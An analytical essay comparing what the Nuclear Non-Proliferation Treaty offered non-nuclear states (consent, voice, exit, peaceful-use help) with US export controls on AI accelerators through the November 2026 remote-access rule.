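# What the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered excluded states that AI chip controls do not

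## The nuclear treaty and the chip rules in outline

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, is a 1968 agreement in which most of the world's states promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, it offered them a treaty that also binds the nuclear powers, help with civilian nuclear technology, and a pledge to work towards disarmament. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the advanced computer chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). These restrictions are American regulations that no other government signed, and they offer no comparable treaty commitments to the countries whose purchases they limit.

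Nearly every state has lived with the NPT for half a century, including many that call it unequal, and a government that wants to limit the spread of computing power may hope for the same patience. Whether it can depends on why the excluded states put up with the treaty. If they did so because they got something in return, chip controls lack what made the treaty acceptable. A sceptic would reply that the nuclear powers kept their promises badly, that the sellers of nuclear technology added controls of their own without asking the buyers, and that the treaty held anyway. On that view, the offer mattered little and chip controls can do without one. To choose between these views, one has to know what the treaty and the chip controls each require, and of whom.

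### Two classes of state

The preamble in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text kept by the UN's disarmament office, justifies the treaty on the grounds that the spread of nuclear weapons "would seriously enhance the danger of nuclear war". The treaty counts a state as a nuclear-weapon state if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Because the cutoff date is fixed, India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join the treaty only by giving up its arsenal.

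Articles I to III contain the obligations. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever" (IAEA Bulletin, *Text of the NPT*, 1985), and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. This wording came out of a dispute in the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union objected that American plans to share nuclear weapons within NATO would put them within West Germany's reach, and held that no agreement was possible while the United States kept that option open. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them.

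Article III adds verification measures, which the treaty calls safeguards. Each non-nuclear-weapon state concludes an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also promotes civilian nuclear power. The state declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors then visit, weigh and sample the material, install seals and cameras, and compare their findings with the state's accounts. They cannot physically stop a government from taking material for a bomb, but they are supposed to notice in time if a significant amount goes missing. For plutonium, the agency's working figure is eight kilograms.

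The second paragraph of Article III bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment designed to produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material. So the treaty has its own export control, but its condition for supply is inspection, which any non-nuclear-weapon state can accept. The nuclear-weapon states have no matching duty to open their arsenals to inspectors, though they have volunteered some civilian sites for inspection.

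About 190 states belong to the NPT. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and South Sudan has not joined since its independence in 2011. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but other parties dispute the legal effect.

In return for accepting the obligations in Articles II and III, the non-nuclear-weapon states received a seat at the conferences that review the treaty every five years and a right to leave it. Article IV also recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to cooperate in its use, and Article VI commits every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

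### Accelerators, licences and chips from Taiwan

An AI model is, for practical purposes, billions of numbers, and a computer trains or runs it by repeatedly multiplying large tables of numbers. An AI accelerator is a chip for that kind of arithmetic. An accelerator such as the H100, from the American company Nvidia, has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time, whereas an ordinary processor does a few calculations at a time. Developers of the largest models connect many thousands of accelerators in one data centre.

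Few companies can supply these chips. Nvidia designs most of them and has other companies make them, mainly in Taiwan. Shivam Kumar writes in Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) that the software engineers use to lay out chips is mostly American, and that the machines that print the finest circuits come from a single Dutch firm, ASML, and contain American components. A country that wanted its own supply would have to replace all of these suppliers.

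The chain gives Washington its leverage, which it uses through export licences, which are government permissions for particular sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences for chips. An applicant tells BIS what it wants to ship, to whom and for what use, and BIS decides under a published policy. A "presumption of denial" means BIS will almost always refuse, while "case-by-case review" means it could decide either way. Besides shipments out of the United States, the rules can require a licence for a reexport from one foreign country to another, or for a transfer between two parties inside the same foreign country.

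The foreign direct product rule lets BIS, an American agency, license sales between foreign companies. Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes an accelerator with American design tools and equipment, and a Taiwanese seller finds a buyer in a third country. Although the chip has never been in the United States, BIS treats it as subject to American export law because American technology produced it, and the seller needs the same licence that a seller in California would need. A foreign firm that ignores this risks being put on the Entity List, a blacklist that cuts companies off from American goods and technology. Kumar thinks firms comply because they need the American market, and he doubts that international law obliges them to.

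Under Article III, a Dutch or Japanese seller of reactor parts checks for safeguards because its own government signed the treaty and wrote the condition into national law. A Taiwanese seller of accelerators may also be subject to its own government's rules, but the American condition applies to it whether or not that government agreed.

### Counting computing power

Nuclear inspectors measure material in kilograms, and BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on.

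The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore

989 × 16 = 15,824.

Multiplying by bit length keeps the choice of number format from changing the result much. With 8-bit numbers, the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second, twice as many as with 16-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 is 15,832. TPP excludes the higher speeds Nvidia advertises for cases where a set share of the numbers are zeros and the chip can skip them.

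BIS uses TPP for both single chips and whole installations. Its October 2023 rule set the main threshold for a single data-centre chip at 4,800 TPP, less than a third of the H100's 15,824. For data centres with customers from certain countries, a November 2026 rule sets an aggregate threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, equal to about 760 H100s. That is a large purchase for a university but a small one for a leading AI developer. As chips improve, fewer are needed to reach the threshold. A data centre would reach it with about 380 accelerators twice as powerful as the H100.

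### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first of the modern chip controls, which targeted China, on 7 October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the follow-up rule, describes them as controls on advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. The 2022 rule covered chips based on two properties, their arithmetic performance and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China versions with slower links, and the 2023 rule dropped the link-speed criterion.

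It also added licence requirements for a set of countries in the Persian Gulf and Central Asia. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) attributes this partly to officials' fear that chips sold there would end up in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that since 17 November 2023 a seller has also needed a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country, even if the company itself is elsewhere, as with a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore.

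In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into three tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and eighteen close allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, and buyers there needed no licence. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which American regulations call Country Group D:5. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a briefing by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Tier 2 was every other country, including most of the Global South as well as Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland.

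The rule capped each Tier 2 country at 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027. Perkins Coie puts that at roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 TPP a chip, which is the H100's figure. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security. A company buying on a small scale could receive the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The Carnegie Endowment thought this too generous, because a buyer with several shell companies could combine their allowances. Large cloud companies could earn a trusted status that let them build beyond a country's cap, but with no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country. For the most advanced systems, the rule also controlled the export of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

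The AI Diffusion Rule's country tiers never operated. In May 2025, shortly before companies would have had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out afterwards, in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, that the provisions remained unchanged in the regulations. BIS formally removed most of them a year and a half after its announcement, in November 2026. Kumar's essay, from June 2026, confuses the announcement with the formal rescission, which it dates to May 2025. It also describes the tiers in the present tense, as a system that sorts every country. The tiers are better evidence of what Washington was prepared to do than of how it has treated any country.

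Meanwhile, the United States eased its controls on China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China and Macau. Kumar names Nvidia's H200 among them and lists conditions that include limits on volume, testing by an independent third party and a 25 per cent tariff. Some advanced chips can therefore lawfully reach China despite the arms embargo, but each sale depends on an American decision, on terms that Washington can alter within months.

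### The November 2026 rule

The present arrangement dates from 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It is an interim final rule, which means that it binds from publication while BIS still collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. The agency's own press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" has been the administration's official term for AI since an executive order changed the vocabulary.)

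Under the rule, sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips may reach buyers who could not lawfully get them directly. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the most detailed law firm reading, adds that the rule restores the earlier licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include the embargoed countries and the Gulf and Central Asian states covered in 2023.

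In the five new countries, chips are exempt from the licence requirement if they go to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in the United States, provided BIS receives regular reports. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia with accelerators without a licence, while a Malaysian company that wants the same chips for the building next door must first apply to Washington for one.

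The other main part concerns data centres, anywhere in the world, that rent computing power to companies from embargoed countries. Such renting was lawful until November 2026. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that giving a customer remote use of a computer is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not buy accelerators could therefore rent them in Malaysia. The new rule restricts this by attaching the licence requirement to the chips, without quite declaring remote use to be an export. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to or for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau.

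A data centre whose only Chinese customer rents 700 H100s is below the threshold, and one whose customer rents 800 is above it. Two sites with 400 each are also above it if their operator has networked them to work as a unit, because the rule adds up such "linked data centers". An operator that installs the chips first and finds the Chinese customer later still needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that were already above the threshold when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case. Recommendation systems like those run by online shops and social media companies are exempt, on the ground that they pose less of a threat.

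The rule also reduces the ways in which chip factories and packaging firms can show that a design from a customer in a licence-required or embargoed country falls outside the controls. It deletes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the tiers, the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that some pieces survive, above all the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS therefore keeps the reach that would have made the tiers enforceable.

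### Who is excluded, and from what

The states excluded under the NPT form a single class and all make the same commitment, while the countries excluded under the chip rules fall into two groups in quite different positions.

Embargoed countries are those under a US arms embargo, and China is by far the most important. The US wants to keep them from having advanced computing power on a large scale because, as BIS says in the November 2026 rule, advanced AI could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. These countries are the closest parallel to the NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states, since both are expected to forgo a capability that others keep. But a non-nuclear-weapon state that forgoes weapons can still have reactors if it accepts inspection. An embargoed country loses access to the chips, whatever the intended use, unless BIS grants a licence or an exemption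 applies, such as the one for recommendation systems. The rules set out no general commitment, comparable to accepting safeguards, that its government could make to gain unrestricted supply.

The United States accepts large numbers of accelerators in licence-required countries such as Malaysia, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, which are not under embargo. In the five newest cases, it waives the licence when the owner is American. It wants these countries to keep the chips, and the computing power, from going any further. The Commerce Department says that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and lists measures it may take, from import restrictions to a lower standing in the American export control system. These governments in effect have a duty to help enforce a regulation they had no part in writing. That duty is more like the one Article III places on nuclear suppliers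 than anything the NPT requires of a state that gives up nuclear weapons.

The size of this second group is also less settled than a treaty's membership. The AI Diffusion Rule would have included most of the world in it, even Poland and Switzerland. The group is much smaller under the November 2026 rule, and the Secretary of Commerce can enlarge it by naming another country.

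## Membership, voice and exit

The Secretary of Commerce can bring a country under the chip licence requirement by naming it. A state took on the duties of a non-nuclear-weapon state under the NPT only by joining the treaty, and it had some chance to change the text during drafting. American and Soviet officials left detailed accounts of the negotiations, which show how much of a chance states had.

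### Drafts from Washington and Moscow

The negotiations took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1961 and chaired jointly. Each tabled a draft of a permanent treaty in 1965, and the two chairmen then settled most of the text in private. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's (2025) declassified history of its work under President Johnson, America's allies knew about these talks, but Washington did not consult them on the wording before it reached tentative agreement with Moscow on Articles I and II in December 1966. West Germany's chancellor responded by publicly attacking William Foster, the chief American negotiator. The two powers refused to reopen those articles afterwards, and rejected requests from Brazil and India for the right to develop nuclear explosives for peaceful uses.

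The treaty's drafters gave way on other articles. Italy, West Germany and their partners in Euratom, the European nuclear agency, held up the safeguards article for most of 1967 because they feared that IAEA inspectors would displace Euratom's own. They relented when the text let them negotiate with the IAEA as a group.

The treaty's duration troubled the same governments. Italy and Japan wanted a right to leave if the nuclear powers made no progress towards disarmament within five years. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, told the Italian ambassador in February 1967 that Moscow would not negotiate on this. The chairmen's draft of August 1967 still made the treaty permanent, with a single conference after five years to review how it was working. In October Italy formally proposed a term of "X" years, renewing automatically for any party that did not give six months' notice. Timerbaev (1999),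 a former Soviet diplomat, adds in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that West Germany's foreign minister suggested five-year renewals. Switzerland, which had no seat on the committee, sent a memorandum objecting to a permanent commitment in such a fast-changing field.

The Americans then suggested a conference 25 years after the treaty came into force, to decide whether to extend it. The Soviets accepted in January 1968 but struck out a clause that would have let any party renounce the treaty after that conference. The Americans were not entirely happy with the cut but accepted it in return for Soviet agreement on safeguards. Under the final text of Article X, a majority of the parties could extend the treaty indefinitely, for one further fixed period or for several, but could not vote to end it.

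Accounts differ on who was responsible for the treaty's 25-year term. Timerbaev writes that Italy's proposals had no influence on the chairmen's text. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, attributes the term to Italy, Germany and other West Europeans, who did not want a permanent obligation if other countries were going to build weapons with impunity. The second account is more plausible, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both wanted a permanent treaty, and the Americans offered a conference after 25 years only when their allies had objected for months. Timerbaev himself calls the outcome an uneasy compromise between nuclear and non-nuclear governments.

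The review conferences came about in a similar way. The Soviet Union at first saw no need for them, but agreed to the first one in exchange for giving the nuclear powers a veto over amendments. West Germany, Romania and Spain asked for automatic conferences every five years. The chairmen accepted a weaker Swedish version, under which a majority of the parties could call one every five years. They also accepted a British proposal that the conferences examine the aims in the treaty's preamble, which cover disarmament in more detail than Article VI. But they refused to put any specific disarmament measure into the articles, although Brazil, India, Romania and others pressed for one.

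### The vote of June 1968

The draft treaty went to the UN General Assembly in April 1968. In mid-May the American and Soviet delegations counted only 60 to 80 likely supporters among the Assembly's 124 states. They then made what the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calls "cosmetic changes", intended to win votes without affecting the substance. They added a paragraph from Mexico on the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, and revised the articles on peaceful uses and peaceful explosions. The accompanying resolution was changed so that the Assembly would "commend" the treaty rather than "endorse" it. Twenty more countries became sponsors, thirteen of them Latin American.

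Ghana, Kenya and other African states resented being pushed to endorse a treaty that South Africa, which was close to a nuclear capability, was not prepared to sign. When an American delegate warned Latin Americans that any amendment could lead to many more, Chile's representative accused him of "arguments of authority". On 12 June the Assembly passed the resolution by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, and India, Brazil, France and Spain were among those that abstained.

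This vote did not bind any country. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, and the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and about sixty other countries signed that day. Those three powers and forty other states had to ratify it before it could come into force, which took until 5 March 1970. Some of the countries best able to build a bomb delayed signing. West Germany signed only in November 1969. Italy also held back. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* recounts that American intelligence reported at the time that "unhappiness over the Treaty runs strong" there, because it gave non-nuclear nations a second-class status. An Indian cabinet committee had decided in April 1968 not to sign the treaty as it stood. The United States had tried what its officials called a "hard-sell" approach, but it failed. India stayed out and so never took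 on the treaty's obligations.

### Amendment and withdrawal

The first Soviet draft would have let a majority that included the nuclear powers impose amendments on every party. Non-nuclear states objected, and the final rule protects them better. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all the nuclear-weapon states and all parties on the IAEA's Board of Governors, and it binds only the states that ratify it. A nuclear-weapon state such as France can therefore block any amendment. Most non-nuclear-weapon states have no such veto, but no amendment can add to their duties without their agreement.

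A party can also withdraw under Article X if it decides that extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, and must describe the events. The drafters took most of this from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The United States added the duty to notify the Security Council, which gives the Council time to respond if it sees a threat to peace. Brazil and Romania opposed this addition without success.

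A State Department analyst identified a well-known weakness in the withdrawal clause before the Assembly had voted. A state could use its membership to come within reach of a bomb, a condition the analyst called "nuclear pregnancy", then give notice and build one. American diplomats used a similar argument against Italy's proposals for an easier exit. In a talk recorded in a National Security Archive document, they argued that parties to a treaty of limited duration would be more likely to start the preparations it allowed, because they could not be sure what the others intended.

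### How the treaty became permanent

The conference that Article X required opened in New York on 17 April 1995. The United States wanted to extend the treaty indefinitely and without conditions. Indonesia proposed rolling periods of 25 years, Nigeria a single fixed period and Venezuela five years. Any of these three proposals would have preserved the bargaining position the Europeans had won in 1968, because the nuclear powers would have had to return for another decision.

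*A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) describes how the United States secured the treaty's extension. The decision seemed to need a majority of all the parties, including those absent, and only 84 of 140 had attended the previous conference, in 1990. With the same turnout, more than four-fifths of those present would have had to vote for extension. American officials expected most of the absentees to support them, so they had the conference moved from Geneva to New York, where more small states keep diplomatic missions. They also persuaded several Pacific microstates to join the treaty in time for the conference. The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for making American warheads, paid for a representative of Palau to fly in. In total, 174 states took part.

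American officials dealt with the opponents one at a time. President Clinton sent messages to Egypt and Mexico. The Secretary of State drew attention to the American-led aid package that had just saved Mexico's economy from collapse. Venezuela's government dropped its opposition in the final week, and its ambassador resigned, saying the government had come under pressure. Thomas Graham, who ran the American campaign, had argued since 1989 that the treaty would stay in force if the conference failed to agree. If he was right, the opponents would have gained nothing from a deadlock.

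The remaining objectors gave up once it was clear that the United States had the votes. UNODA records that the parties then agreed to the extension without a vote. The decision, which America's Best History reproduces, states only that "a majority exists among States party to the Treaty" for an indefinite extension. The conference also strengthened the review process with preparatory meetings, adopted a list of disarmament aims that included a test ban, and called for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East.

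Craig and colleagues consider this a defeat for the states that had wanted to make extension conditional on disarmament. The aims were not legally binding, no one could enforce them, and the non-nuclear states had given away their only leverage. They attribute the defeat to the collapse of the Soviet Union, after which non-aligned countries could no longer play the superpowers off against each other. Mexico's ambassador, Miguel Marín-Bosch, said that his side used to play in the stadium of the Cold War and now had to play in "Yankee Stadium".

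Others at the conference saw the extension differently. Its president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, regarded it as a shared commitment to move towards a world without nuclear weapons. Timerbaev stresses that the nuclear powers had to reaffirm their disarmament pledges to get the extension. Canada's ambassador, who had campaigned for it, admitted that powerful states had applied pressure but thought it simplistic to attribute the result to that pressure.

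Craig and colleagues have the stronger argument about the terms of the deal, since the promises were plainly weaker than the permanent obligation the non-nuclear states accepted. It is less clear how many governments had to be pressured to agree. Italy said it now worried less about the arms race than about new states or terrorists getting the bomb. A South African delegate asked how a country whose own interests led it to the American position could avoid seeming to have given in. Craig and colleagues attribute such changes of mind to American dominance too. That makes their thesis hard to refute, because both sincere agreement with Washington and giving in to it count as evidence for the thesis.

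### From announcement to force in four days

BIS announced the November 2026 chip rule in a press release dated 15 November. The rule took effect on the 19th, with 30 days' grace for some shipments already on their way. BIS did not write the rule itself, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen that happen with a BIS rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can lawfully act this quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it change its rules without first giving notice or taking comments, as it notes in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, and in November it suspended the change for a year. The 2026 document, itself an example of such a quick rule change, prolonged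 the suspension by two months on the day it was due to end.

Comments on the November rule close two months after the rule took effect. Anyone can comment through a US government website, and BIS can revise the rule in response or leave it unchanged. In 1967, by contrast, Italy was commenting on a draft treaty that would not bind it until it ratified the final text.

The five countries that the rule adds received a reason, the risk of diversion, but no hearing. Under the text that the Bureau of Industry and Security published, the Secretary of Commerce is required to consult only officials who work for the same president before adding another country. The government of the country concerned has no part in the decision.

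Foreign governments still have some influence, even without a treaty that provides for their objections. Morrison Foerster recalls that partners and allies, as well as industry, protested against the AI Diffusion Rule before BIS dropped it, so the rule's tiers were abandoned partly because of objections from outside the United States. But this influence depends on how much the administration in office cares about the objector, and foreign governments compete with people who have votes in Washington. In January 2026 a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would ban exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for two years and require Congress to approve individual licences.

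### Kumar's objection

Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, argued against this approach in a June 2026 essay for Völkerrechtsblog. He accepts that the controls may serve legitimate security interests, but objects that one state has ranked all the others, by its own criteria, for access to something on which their economic development will depend. Countries in the middle tier had no forum to contest their rank, no right to an explanation and no appeal. The comment period was formally open to them, but gave them no real chance to challenge the system's premises. Kumar concludes that the arrangement undermines the sovereign equality of states, which the UN Charter recognises, and the right to development, which the General Assembly declared in 1986.

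This argument is weaker legally than politically. Sovereign equality does not oblige any state to sell its goods, and a General Assembly declaration does not bind states as a treaty does. The tiers he wrote about never operated, but his procedural complaint applies equally to the November rule, which used the same method to put Brazil and four Asian countries in a less favourable category.

Kumar wants access rules to rest on public and principled criteria, with a say for the affected states and some procedure for review. He acknowledges that such criteria would also sort states, and that the technologically strong would have the most influence over which criteria count as principled. He argues that shared governance would still be better than none, because the affected states would take part in decisions and could see the grounds for them.

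He also lists the NPT among the systems that powerful states built without the consent of those they classified, which is only half right. States could not appeal the cutoff date of 1 January 1967, but a state that disliked its classification could stay out of the treaty, as India did.

### A complaint at the World Trade Organization

Governments can take a complaint to one place, the World Trade Organization (WTO), though it offers them little. China began a case there against the chip controls in December 2022 by requesting consultations, the first step in a dispute. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to settle national security questions.

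The main WTO agreement on goods, the GATT, generally forbids members to restrict exports by means other than duties, and that ban can cover licence requirements. Article XXI makes an exception for action that a member "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. It specifically lists action relating to fissionable materials, so a government that refuses to sell reactor fuel can rely on that exception. For chips, the United States would have to rely on the exceptions for military supplies or for an "emergency in international relations".

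The United States has long maintained that only the state invoking Article XXI can judge whether it applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in *Russia — Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a case Ukraine brought over Russian limits on goods crossing Russia. The panel held that it could decide whether an emergency existed. It found that one did, left Russia broad discretion over how to protect its interests, and ruled in Russia's favour.

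China would probably have trouble with this precedent, since the United States can point to serious tensions between the two countries. Brazil or Malaysia might have a better case, because Washington would have to explain why an emergency involving China justifies restrictions on them. Even so, no panel had applied the GATT to AI chip controls when Kumar wrote, and a victory might have little effect. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since the end of 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments to it. A government that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing.

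The NPT is no better in this respect. It has no procedure for taking another party to court, and a state that believes the nuclear powers have broken their promises can complain at a review conference or leave.

### What a signature was worth

It is fair to question how freely many states consented to the NPT. Timerbaev, whose side gained from the treaty, acknowledges that the Soviet Union and the United States set the terms of its main provisions. Brazil called the treaty unjust for decades and joined in 1998, after the Cold War had ended and, according to one Brazilian official, the room for manoeuvre "had vanished".

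The sceptic can add that a country doesn't need the buyer's consent to refuse to export chips, because the refusal doesn't oblige the buyer to do anything. The NPT needed consent because it restricted what governments did on their own territory with their own materials, and only their promise could bind them to that. Kumar concedes that states have a recognised right to control what leaves their territory, and that international law limits this right only modestly.

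This answer works well for chips exported from California, but less well when the United States regulates a sale by a Taiwanese company to a Malaysian one. It also does not cover the US request that governments such as Malaysia's stop chips from being passed on to China. Like the NPT's requirements, that request calls on governments to act within their own territory, and the United States backs it with threats.

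Membership also gave states some protection against new demands. If a country ratified the NPT in 1970, no later amendment could add to its duties without its agreement. The exception was the treaty's duration, which a majority could extend over the objections of the rest, but every party had accepted that procedure when it joined. BIS has changed Malaysia's position three times in less than two years, with the AI Diffusion Rule, its abandonment and the November 2026 rule. Malaysia did not agree to any of these changes, and it has no treaty to withdraw from.

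The two superpowers made concessions in 1968 because they needed signatures. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told his leadership that the treaty would have meaning only if West Germany and comparable industrial states joined, and those states had objected most to a permanent commitment. BIS needs no foreign signature to put a chip rule into force, so the governments affected have little leverage over its text. They have more leverage over enforcement, since American officials cannot inspect a warehouse in Johor without Malaysia's permission.

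## Help with peaceful uses under the treaty

In May 1968, the American and Soviet delegations rewrote several articles to win votes, including Article IV, on peaceful nuclear energy. Their March draft had given parties a right to exchange scientific and technological information. The final text adds equipment and materials, and every party undertakes to facilitate the exchange. The US arms control agency considered that spring's changes cosmetic, but developing countries have quoted the new wording at nuclear meetings ever since.

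### The wording of Article IV

The first paragraph of Article IV, in the text kept by UNODA, protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination. Lawyers would call this a saving clause, because it stops anyone from reading the rest of the treaty as a ban on civilian nuclear work. Governments were already free to build reactors before the treaty existed, so what they received was a written assurance that they could still have reactors if they gave up nuclear weapons. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* (2026), a commentary on the latest review conference, instead describes peaceful technology as a "granted right" that states received for renouncing weapons.

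They had reason to want that in writing, because much of the equipment can be used to make both reactor fuel and weapons. Most power reactors need uranium in which the share of the isotope uranium-235 has been raised from under 1 per cent to a few per cent. The same machines can raise it to about 90 per cent, a level suitable for a bomb.

A state must exercise its Article IV right "in conformity with Articles I and II", so a non-nuclear-weapon state that runs a reactor to make plutonium for a weapon cannot invoke it. Disputes arise when equipment could serve peaceful or military purposes and other governments doubt the owner's intentions. Iran has long argued that its right covers enrichment. American officials have answered that the treaty does not mention a right to enrich, and that a state in breach of its safeguards obligations cannot rely on Article IV. Iran's reading fits the general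 wording better, since Japan, Germany and Brazil all enrich uranium under safeguards and hardly anyone calls that a violation. But that reading does not settle whether a state keeps the right while it is in breach.

The second paragraph of Article IV requires all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Those "in a position to do so" must also contribute to the development of nuclear energy elsewhere, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states, and with the needs of poorer regions in mind. The paragraph doesn't specify an amount, technology, recipient or date, and each government judges for itself what is possible and what it can afford. France could, for example, refuse Indonesia's request for a reactor because it doubts that Indonesia can pay, without breaking the treaty.

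SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, also reads the article this way. It points out that the treaties on biological and chemical weapons contain similar promises of exchange, and that none of the three treaties obliges a party to transfer technology. A supplier that refused all civilian cooperation with every non-nuclear-weapon state would be harder to defend, because the undertaking would then have no content. Article III adds a smaller protection by requiring that inspections not hamper the economic or technological development of the states that accept them.

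### Explosions for hire

Article V makes a much more specific promise, which was never fulfilled. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours and to free natural gas from rock. Because such a device is in practice a bomb, the treaty barred non-nuclear-weapon states from having one and offered them explosions as a service instead. The nuclear powers would make the benefits available as cheaply as possible, with no charge for research and development. An international body would handle requests, and negotiations on the arrangements were to begin soon after the treaty came into force.

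The parties never concluded an agreement under Article V to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. The United States closed its programme in 1977, after years of tests that caused radioactive contamination and led to no commercial use. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred peaceful explosions on its own territory and stopped in 1988. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, prohibits all nuclear explosions, and in 2000 the NPT's review conference agreed to interpret Article V in light of that treaty. The non-nuclear-weapon states lost little, because the explosions turned out to be a poor method of excavation.

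### How a country gets help

Much of the help for poorer countries comes through the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Programme. The programme is older than the NPT, since the agency opened in 1957 and began sending out experts and equipment soon after. Any member of the agency can apply, even one outside the treaty such as Pakistan, which has received projects for decades. In June 2026, the ambassador of India, which is also outside the treaty, addressed the agency's board on its work on behalf of the developing countries' caucus (G-77 and China, 2026).

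Projects mostly consist of advice, training and equipment. According to EU (2026), a statement to the same board meeting, the largest areas of spending in 2025 were health and nutrition, food and agriculture, and safety and security. A health project might train the physicists who run a hospital's radiotherapy machines. In agriculture, scientists use radiation to produce new crop varieties. In water projects, they measure isotopes to learn the groundwater's age and whether rain replenishes it. For nuclear power, the agency trains regulators and reviews a government's plans for its first reactor, but does not pay for the reactor.

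A government applies for help through a national liaison officer, who gathers proposals from ministries, hospitals and laboratories for each two-year cycle. The agency's staff select proposals and develop them with the applicants, and its Board of Governors approves the programme. For 2026 and 2027 the staff proposed 452 projects, according to AllMind's summary of an IAEA report. The agency then buys the equipment, recruits the experts and finds places for trainees. The recipient promises not to use the help for weapons, and most recipients pay a charge of 5 per cent of the cost of their national projects.

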